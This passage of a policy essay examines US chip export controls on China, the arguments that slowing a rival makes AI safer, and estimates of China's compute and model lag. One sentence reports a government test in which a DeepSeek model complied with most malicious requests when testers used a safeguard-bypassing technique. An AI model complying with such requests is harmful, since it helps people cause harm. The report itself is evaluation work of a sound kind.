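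Chhabra confirmed part of this account in a September 2025 podcast interview with Jordan Schneider, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He was then head of national security policy at Anthropic, which supports chip controls. He said that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. He also said that the use of chips to model nuclear weapons was the easiest reason for the controls for people to understand, but that this work was not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

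AI was therefore more central to the decision than the official reasons suggested, but this doesn't mean the purpose was AI safety. The officials who thought about AGI feared that China would develop it first, and that a country with such a system could use it to build better ones and extend its lead. The motives in WIRED's account do not include a fear that nobody would be able to control the system.

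### From dependence to denial

Khan and Flynn's plan worked only if China kept buying foreign chips. While it did, the US government could block sales to particular buyers and keep the option of blocking all sales. By 2021 some officials thought this approach was no longer enough. A Chinese company that could not make advanced chips could still buy the best ones from Nvidia and train powerful models on them.

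For years, US policy had aimed to keep China one or two generations behind in chips. According to Carnegie's researchers, officials gave this up because a developer can make up for older chips by using more of them, so a fixed gap between chips does not guarantee a gap between AI models. The NSC staff also assumed that AI capability would keep growing with computing power, and that early restrictions would therefore have a large effect later. Chhabra argues that the idea of letting a rival stay two generations behind became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major enemy planning to fight it.

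When transformative AI arrives largely determines whether dependence or denial is the better policy. If it is decades away, it makes sense to keep selling chips and save the leverage for a crisis, but if it is a few years away, the chips sold in the meantime may matter more than any leverage they preserve. Officials who expected AGI soon therefore had a reason to abandon CSET's earlier advice, while colleagues worried only about missiles did not have that reason.

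Chhabra also came to doubt that China's dependence on foreign suppliers would last. By 2025 he was arguing that China buys a technology until it can make it and then pushes out the foreign supplier, and that there was almost no chance of stopping it from building its own chip industry. He saw the export controls as a way to use the years before that happened.

On paper, the October 2022 rules met Flynn's condition for controlling chips, since BIS restricted the equipment at the same time. But Flynn had also asked for strict enforcement of the equipment controls, and Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, doubts that it happened. She explained why in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. She said CSET's research had focused on equipment and that the case for controlling some of it was "really solid", because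 doing so kept China dependent on American chips.

She thought officials had too little time and attention for both policies, and the debate moved to chips. The government did not implement the equipment controls very rigorously, and it granted licences that some of her colleagues questioned. She called this "kind of a mistake". A person familiar with the equipment makers' lobbying told The Wire China that the companies had cooperated up to a point, which persuaded officials to write narrow rules and let the companies keep much of their Chinese business.

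Toner thought it reasonable to try to limit China's stock of advanced chips if the aim was to stop it from building very advanced AI, but she complained that the government never settled on an aim. Officials first spoke of military uses and human rights abuses, many of which do not need large clusters of data-centre chips, and then of advanced AI. By 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was defining victory as a larger American share of the chip market, so selling chips to China counted as winning. Toner thought politicians could support the controls without a clear goal because hostility to China was one of the few things they agreed on.

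Toner has a reason to distance CSET's research from the policy that has drawn the most criticism, but Matheny's letter and the papers by Flynn and Khan support her account of what CSET advised. However, some of the officials who went beyond that advice were her former colleagues.

### The 2023 and 2024 rules

The administration had planned to update the controls every year as chips improved. In October 2023 it responded to Nvidia's A800 and H800 with a rule based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. The rule also covered some gaming chips. BIS extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. During months of argument before the rule, Commerce had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House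 had refused.

In October 2024 news broke that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, and BIS tightened its scrutiny of chip factories. That December BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its wider claim of authority over foreign-made equipment. In its last days the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which limited AI chip sales worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the rule.

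### How much depended on the research

Jacob Davis argued in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2023, that longtermists were "key players" in Biden's decision. He relied on public documents, including the testimony and publications of Matheny, Khan and Flynn, and on the record of Schmidt's commission. He also claimed that the controls had failed to hold back Chinese AI research and had disrupted global supply chains.

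Some of Davis's evidence is weak. He counted Kevin Wolf among the advocates who had come from CSET, but Wolf joined it only in February 2022, after years as a senior official in charge of export controls. Davis also treated Flynn's paper as a forerunner of the October rules without mentioning that Flynn had advised against broad controls on chips.

Effective altruists who replied to the article online conceded part of its case. One critic agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and that rising tension with China was a real concern, but rejected the claim about supply chains, arguing that China made perhaps a tenth of the world's chips and most factories had spare capacity. Others disputed that Schmidt was a longtermist, to which some replied that a movement cannot disown everyone who does harm while acting on its ideas. The replies did not refute the article's main charge,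 but neither side examined in detail what the government would have done without CSET.

There is good evidence that CSET made a difference. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through possible controls. The CSET group took office with a plan, and a former Commerce official said Chhabra had "a clear sense of purpose" from his first day. The group had to overcome opposition from Treasury and the companies, so the outcome was not settled in advance.

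But the Trump administration had already taken several of the same steps. The Commerce Department required licences for some AI software in January 2020 (Bown 2020), and *The Missing Chips* (Bown 2021) describes the Huawei restrictions as an attempt to starve the company of inputs, especially semiconductors. The administration also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. According to WIRED, traditional concerns about military power, human rights and fair markets were enough to justify these steps. McGuire told The Wire China that his commission had identified the chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown that the legal tools existed.

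Other think tanks besides CSET were working on the problem. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (April 2020) urged democracies to take a new approach to high-end technology exports, with chips as its case study. It was published before either of the CNAS grants described earlier. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2020), advised agreeing export controls with allies rather than imposing them unilaterally. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China. Export controls also had support in both parties, and after October 2022 Republicans in Congress wanted them to go further.

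Some equipment controls were therefore likely no matter who worked in the White House. Washington was already blocking ASML's best machines, and the commission had recommended more controls. The countrywide ban on advanced chips is harder to explain without considering the people involved. The first Trump administration had aimed its chip restrictions at named companies, and Wolf recalls that everybody expected the rule it used against Huawei to be a one-off. A small group, several of whom had come from CSET, chose to extend that rule to AI chips for all of China.

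Even so, the group may only have made the ban happen sooner. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the rules, and any administration would then have looked closely at sales of AI chips to China. Without the group, the ban might have come about a year later, though this is a guess. That delay would have mattered, because Chinese companies could have spent the year buying H100s.

Later events are some further evidence that the staff mattered. In 2025 the second Trump administration closed the NSC directorate that had driven the controls. That August it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20 chip, which it had restricted earlier in the year, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. But Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied the president in person, and the administration was using export controls as leverage in trade talks, so the loss of the staff is only part of the explanation.

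Open Philanthropy had less influence than the people it funded. WIRED describes the four CSET alumni as experts with varying backgrounds who crossed paths at the center, and the White House might have hired some of them anyway. The grant gave them a place to work together before they entered government. It also paid for research on chipmaking equipment that helped them answer Treasury, and for Flynn's advice to hold off on a broad ban on chips.

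## Why slowing a rival might make AI safer

Beating China to advanced AI isn't enough for a donor who fears losing control of AI. Supporters of export controls who share this fear make four other arguments: the leader gets time for safety work, coordination is easier among fewer frontier developers, fewer dangerous models spread, and a rival short of chips has a reason to make a deal. Each argument works only if someone behaves in a particular way once the rival has slowed, and supporters often don't mention this condition.

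### How a lead could buy safety

Anthropic makes the argument about time in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls to secure a 12- to 24-month lead over China. It expects that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain if they fell behind, but the argument is older than the company. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at the Future of Humanity Institute, put it in a simple mathematical form.

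In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if another team's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose system works, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

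Suppose two teams both know that one of them is ahead in capability by D, and the leader chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, the leader's system works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e when it does, so the follower expects s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must set its own safety just below s − D. It gets 1 if its own system works, so it expects almost s − D. The follower therefore does better by overtaking if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than D/e. The most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

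With D = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the teams undercut each other until the leader's safety falls to 0.2. If both start with complete precautions, the follower expects 0.5 from staying behind and almost 0.9 from cutting its safety by a little over a tenth and winning. So it cuts, the leader cuts slightly to get back in front, and the follower cuts again. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, because the follower then expects 0.1 whether it cuts again or stays behind.

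| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, but if the same measure also doubles enmity, safety returns to 0.2. A chip export control therefore helps in this model only if it lengthens the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead does, as the last row shows. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, whereas export controls restrict technology sharing.

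A lead (D) of 1 means the leader could take every precaution and still draw level with a follower who took none. If complete precautions would delay a developer by a year, a lead of 0.1 is about five weeks, and Anthropic's 12 months would be enough for complete safety at any level of enmity in the table. If the delay would be five years, 12 months is a lead of only 0.2. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the model can't show how many months of lead are enough.

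### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues presented their model as a simplification. Each team chooses once, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* leaves out whether rivals can observe each other and coordinate over time. Every team has the same enmity towards every other. A disaster costs all teams the same, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. The model treats safety as a level of precaution that each team sets, not as knowledge that builds up over the years. So it supports the claim that a lead lets a team be careful, but it doesn't address the claim that researchers would use extra time to solve problems.

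The result D/e also requires both sides to know the size of the lead. When no team knows anyone's capability, safety in the model depends on the number of teams, their enmity and how much capability matters, so the size of the lead has no effect on it. Estimates of AI capabilities are often imprecise, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

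The model assumes that only the winner builds anything, so a developer who stays behind can't hurt anyone. In reality a slowed developer keeps working and may take more risks to catch up. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. How people play a stylised game is weak evidence of how Chinese laboratories behave, but the result is a reason to doubt that slowing a rival leaves its behaviour unchanged.

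A state can also go to war, which a team in the model can't. If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would let the United States neutralise their nuclear weapons, they might be quicker to fight in a crisis, even if the belief was wrong. Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three dangers of a race, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. A very long American lead makes being overtaken less likely but may increase the fear that could lead to war.

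In newer models, the players can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the better system is beyond what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is high, a firm in the lead races to a chosen distance past that point, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

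This supports the case for the controls, because a profit-seeking leader uses its lead for safety without being forced to. But it does so only if the danger is large. Two level firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research only if the risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If full speed raised profits by 20 per cent a year and safety research advanced at half that speed, the risk would have to be above 10 per cent a year. A leader that put the risk at 1 per cent would keep racing, however far ahead it was.

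### Whether the leader would spend its lead

D is the distance to the nearest rival, and for an American company that rival is usually another American company. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model's behaviour match human intentions). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical repost of news coverage, he called the delay very substantial because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He said they rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

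On Amodei's figures, six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead over China, but it could be half or more of the lead over the next American company. Even if China were two years behind, Anthropic would still be competing with OpenAI and Google, so a longer lead over China doesn't by itself give an American laboratory more time. It would if American companies agreed to slow down together, or if the US government made them, because the Chinese laboratories would then be the nearest competitors not bound by the same rule. The argument about time therefore depends on domestic regulation or an industry agreement, and export controls provide neither.

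In September 2026 Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to the speed of AI progress while their governments kept advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. According to Alberto's commentary on the proposal, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. That view makes the government more likely to use a lead to go faster.

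In the 2013 model, every precaution directly reduces the lead. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that a slowdown would use up less of the lead than that, because Chinese laboratories get much of their progress by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after the price has dropped. The analysis estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nothing to follow.

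A leader who slows down therefore also slows the rival. If American companies delayed each new model's release by six months for more testing, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies can use would shrink the lead more, but ChinaTalk expects some of it to remain, partly because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. These are one analyst's estimates from limited data. Delaying releases also doesn't prevent accidents with systems that a company already runs internally.

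Critics doubt that the leader will pause to use its lead for safety. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes US policy as both helping American companies pursue AGI and holding China back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes such sacrifices, but thinks Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself.

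A more basic objection is that the controls slow China but not the companies at the frontier. Someone who expects a disaster whichever company builds very powerful AI first gains nothing from ensuring that the company is American. The controls could even speed up the frontier a little. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip it can't sell in China goes to another buyer, and the largest buyers are American. Defenders answer that a slower China gives American companies less of an excuse to rush. That is plausible in Washington, where fear of China is a common argument against regulation, but less plausible for companies whose closest competitors are also American and only a few months ahead or behind.

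### Fewer developers and fewer dangerous models

Coordination is easier in a small group, and in the 2013 model a smaller group is usually safer even without any agreement. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the likely gap between the best two shrinks as more teams join. If capabilities vary over a range as wide as the enmity, the chance of disaster is n/(n + 1) for n teams, or two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites newer work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who similarly found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

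Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. On the formula above, removing DeepSeek would have cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent if that reduced the number of competitors from four to three, or from 86 to 83 per cent if it reduced them from six to five. The real benefit could be bigger, since the model assumes equal enmity between all teams, and American companies probably mind losing to China more than losing to one another. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

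The argument about the spread of dangerous models doesn't depend on how a race ends. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, after which anyone can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the model. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

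Controls can only delay such releases, but a delay may help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its model Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had published a comparable model first, attackers would have had it at the same time as Firefox. This is the best example of a lead improving safety, although the main evidence comes from Anthropic and the example concerns misuse by people, not loss of control.

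The argument gets weaker if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, and Anthropic says that they seem to be moving that way. It also depends on who counts as a safe owner. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to an essay by Zilan Qian, defends the controls as a way to limit the number of people who hold powerful AI. But its author admits that American researchers tend to assume, without argument, that the holders should be the United States or a group of democracies. A Chinese researcher who is just as afraid of AI has no reason to agree. The author also doubts that safety yet requires limits on Chinese frontier models, since current models seem to him well below the dangerous level. He proposes instead to refuse chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power under monitoring.

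### Whether to offer a deal first

Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage. The idea is that a country short of chips will accept limits it would otherwise refuse. This works only if China believes that accepting the limits would get it the chips. But no agreement on AI safety would remove the military and human rights concerns that were the official reasons for the October 2022 controls. When the second Trump administration did bargain with the controls, it got a share of the revenue from Nvidia's H20.

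Some people in the effective altruism movement think Washington should have first offered China an international framework for AI safety, warned Beijing that refusing would lead to controls, and imposed them only if it refused. They compare this approach to the sanctions on Russia, which Western governments tied explicitly to its war against Ukraine. They also think that a plan to crush the Chinese industry first and regulate afterwards is dangerous, because if it fails, the United States would face a hostile competitor with no agreement in place.

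Other members of the movement reply that only a president could try one strategy and then the other. A researcher or donor has to allow for officials pursuing several strategies at once, of which agreement with China may be the least likely. They expect that lifting the controls unilaterally would do little to bring about an agreement and would leave the United States worse off if none came. This is a good argument against giving up existing controls for nothing, but a weaker defence of imposing them without a stated condition, since an offer attached to the controls would have kept most of their effect. Amodei's justification is more modest. He wrote in 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, supported chip controls and other measures that "preserve optionality" because stronger action seemed politically impossible.

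Theory gives only mixed support to the idea of bargaining from a large lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with adjustable speeds, a leader can pause by itself, but a firm that is behind always races, so the two firms hold back together only when they are level. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies without binding agreements and think it might also apply to the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin*, also by them, models firms that can't be sure their rival is rational enough ever to stop. Every outcome is a race that ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms almost always stop when trust is high. If China takes a control as proof of American hostility, the control could therefore destroy the trust that an agreement needs, even while it lengthens the lead.

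Writers also disagree about whether China is in the same race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind the American ones and getting ahead in applications such as robots and weapons. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, which implies that pressure meant to help the United States win could lead China to start racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

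Export controls and talks with China can go on at the same time. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests leaving them to different people, with the government and RAND working on controls while safety organisations such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese laboratories. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them, alongside measures to protect American leadership. Verification would be very important. Anthropic has said that a pause could hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American.

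### How near superintelligence is

In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued that the strictest chip export controls make sense only if superintelligence is close and needs the best American chips. Delaying China by a few years could then let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. Otherwise, the United States gives up the world's largest chip market and helps Chinese chipmakers fill it. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had written in *Foreign Affairs* that many decisions about the controls depend on the same question. They concluded that if superintelligence is achievable, Washington should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them.

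The two sides differed mainly over the facts. The Brookings commentary claimed that progress had hit a wall, which now looks doubtful. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting in *When AI builds itself* that AI was already speeding up its own development, and that a system able to design its successor could arrive before most institutions were ready. By November its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems. These are a company's own reports, and faster coding need not lead to superintelligence. But they are hard to reconcile with a plateau, so the condition Brookings set for strict controls is closer to being met than when the commentary appeared.

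Which controls are worth having also depends on when superintelligence arrives. A new chip factory takes several years to build, so if superintelligence arrives by 2028, controls on chipmaking equipment will matter little, and each country's computing power will depend largely on the chips already in data centres. Limits on chip sales and rented compute could still matter. If it arrives after about 2035, China will probably have had time to build much of the industry it lacks. Defenders of the controls within the effective altruism movement therefore think they provide most of their value between 2025 and 2035. A donor who expects superintelligence in the 2040s has less reason to fund efforts to preserve a lead that may be gone by then, and more reason to care how the two governments get on in the meantime.

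## How far the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls can help safety through a longer American lead only if they lengthen it, and the size of the lead doesn't show whether they have. If Chinese models trail American ones by six months now and would have trailed by five months without the controls, the controls delayed China by one month. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them, so there is good evidence of how far behind China is, but much less evidence of how much American policy contributed to the gap.

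### How much computing power China has

Estimates of the American lead in compute range from threefold to sixteenfold, largely because analysts count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips, and projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The Chinese total consisted of 790,000 of Nvidia's A800s and H800s, 1.9 million of the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule, and 1.9 million Ascend processors from Huawei. The paper counted an Ascend as equal to Nvidia's best chip, which understated the gap. It also left out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, which overstated the gap.

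In October 2026, IFP instead measured computing power in H100-equivalents, each being the amount of work that one of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. It put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, and forecast 8.8 million in 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report by ServerNews. Both totals are 4.6 million by coincidence. IFP expected chips designed in the United States to supply about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, and it used its own report to call for tighter controls.

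Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, relays two more estimates, from Epoch AI and RAND.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | End of 2025, projected | Number of accelerators | 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, relayed by Tao | 2025 | Share of the world's AI compute (70 and 15 per cent) | 5 to 1 |
| RAND, relayed by Tao | 2025 | High-performance clusters | Up to 10 to 1 |
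| IFP, relayed by ServerNews | October 2026 | Compute for training AI | 16 to 1 |

The later estimates are higher, but this doesn't show that the gap grew, since no two rows measure the same thing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) instead counts the world's advanced AI clusters by location, which doesn't show who uses them. It found that almost three-quarters were in the United States in May 2025.

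Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships, ServerNews reports. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Huawei is more optimistic, saying that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will go on sale in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that it has installed more than 1,000 of its large Atlas 900 systems.

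National totals may matter less than how much compute one laboratory can use at once. CSIS argued that China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and might keep pace until clusters reached several hundred thousand. It expected this approach to fail by 2030 if a single frontier model then needs millions of chips. Few Chinese companies are near that scale. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

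### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies get a large part of their best compute from data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. IFP estimated this compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites IFP's estimate that it makes up 24 per cent of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated a fifth in November 2026, down from ChinaTalk's April estimate of more than a third. The estimate changed because ChinaTalk used a new model of Chinese supply, so these figures depend heavily on their assumptions.

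Rented chips matter more for the best models than their share suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk raises the rented share to a third, or about 1.2 million H100s, when it counts only compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. If DePue is right, the laboratories must have rented or smuggled the chips, because the US government has never approved Blackwell sales to China.

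Smuggling is harder to measure. In June 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single case could change that estimate. Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, on suspicion that it sent some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars it spent would have bought about 33,000 chips.

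By the middle estimate, the chips smuggled in 2024 would make up about 3 per cent of the Chinese compute that IFP counted two years later. Renting therefore probably gives China more compute than smuggling does, though several years of smuggling near the top of the range could rival it.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long China takes to match each American score. It reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In October 2026, IFP used the same index to estimate a lag of 6.5 months.

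The gap between open and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American models, though people often treat them as the same. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put that gap at four to eight months. The open-closed and US-China comparisons overlap because Chinese companies publish many of their best models, but American companies also publish some models, and Chinese companies keep some closed. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the gap between open and closed models could grow while the gap between China and the United States stayed the same.

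The averages also cover different periods, since the seven-month one goes back to 2023 and the four-month one covers only 2026. If the best open model is Chinese, China's lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag on the same date, because China's best model is at least as good as its best open one. This is a reason to suspect that China's lag was sometimes shorter than 6.5 months in 2026.

Other evidence is mixed. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a joint US–UK assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did significantly worse than the newest American models on cyber tasks. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed.

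The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A formula like the one used to rank chess players turns the votes into points. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The gap as a percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but the 39-point difference implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage, but Arena measures which answers people like in everyday use, and two models with similar scores can differ greatly at finding software vulnerabilities.

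In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up. She thinks the commentators mistake ambitions for achievements. Epoch AI's numbers also show a lag of about half a year, but because that lag is steady, China is improving as fast as the United States.

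### Why a sixteen-fold gap is worth only half a year

Chinese AI trails American AI by 6.5 months, much less than might be expected given that China has a sixteenth of the training compute. IFP calculated that the American compute advantage would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories make up about half of that by training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. The Chinese government denies that its companies do this aggressively or maliciously.

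How many months of lead a compute advantage gives depends on how fast the leaders' compute grows. If a sixteen-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, IFP must be assuming that the leaders' effective compute grows about thirteen-fold a year, which is plausible only if it counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Sastry and colleagues reported a long-run trend, counting hardware alone, in which the compute used to train notable models doubles every six months. At that rate, a sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings, or a two-year lead.

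The compute gap is between one and two years, but the model gap is about half a year. Distillation explains part of the difference, and copying published methods probably explains some of the rest. ChinaTalk estimates that following American laboratories saves China about seven months, which is close to IFP's estimate.

### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 rivalled the best American models, and the company said it had trained the underlying model, V3, for about $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Opponents of the controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, while supporters took it as a reason to tighten them.

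DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculates the $6 million by pricing 2.79 million chip-hours at $2 each. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days. The figure leaves out the cost of earlier research, failed experiments and buying the chips. DeepSeek could buy the H800 legally until BIS changed the rules in October 2023.

DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but saves compute by using only about 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. DeepSeek's engineers also compressed what the model keeps in memory and stored many numbers at lower precision. These methods suited a company with too few chips and slow connections between them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek as evidence that laboratories adapt to hardware limits, and concludes that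 controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow China, though it accepts that they limit Chinese companies' compute.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He guessed that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods were less efficient. Supporters of the controls often quote him. He had an interest in the controls being lifted, but there is little reason to think he was trying to influence Washington, since he was speaking to a Chinese audience six months before R1 made his company famous.

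Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the industry's usual fall in prices. On this view, DeepSeek was following the normal trend well and might have led with more chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Amodei's estimate agrees with Epoch AI's average lag.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it has. Amodei cited reports of about 50,000 from the same Nvidia generation as the H100, some bought legally and some possibly smuggled. House investigators alleged in April 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on restricted Nvidia chips and extracted capabilities from American models. The company's published figures cover only single training runs, so it could have a much larger stock for research.

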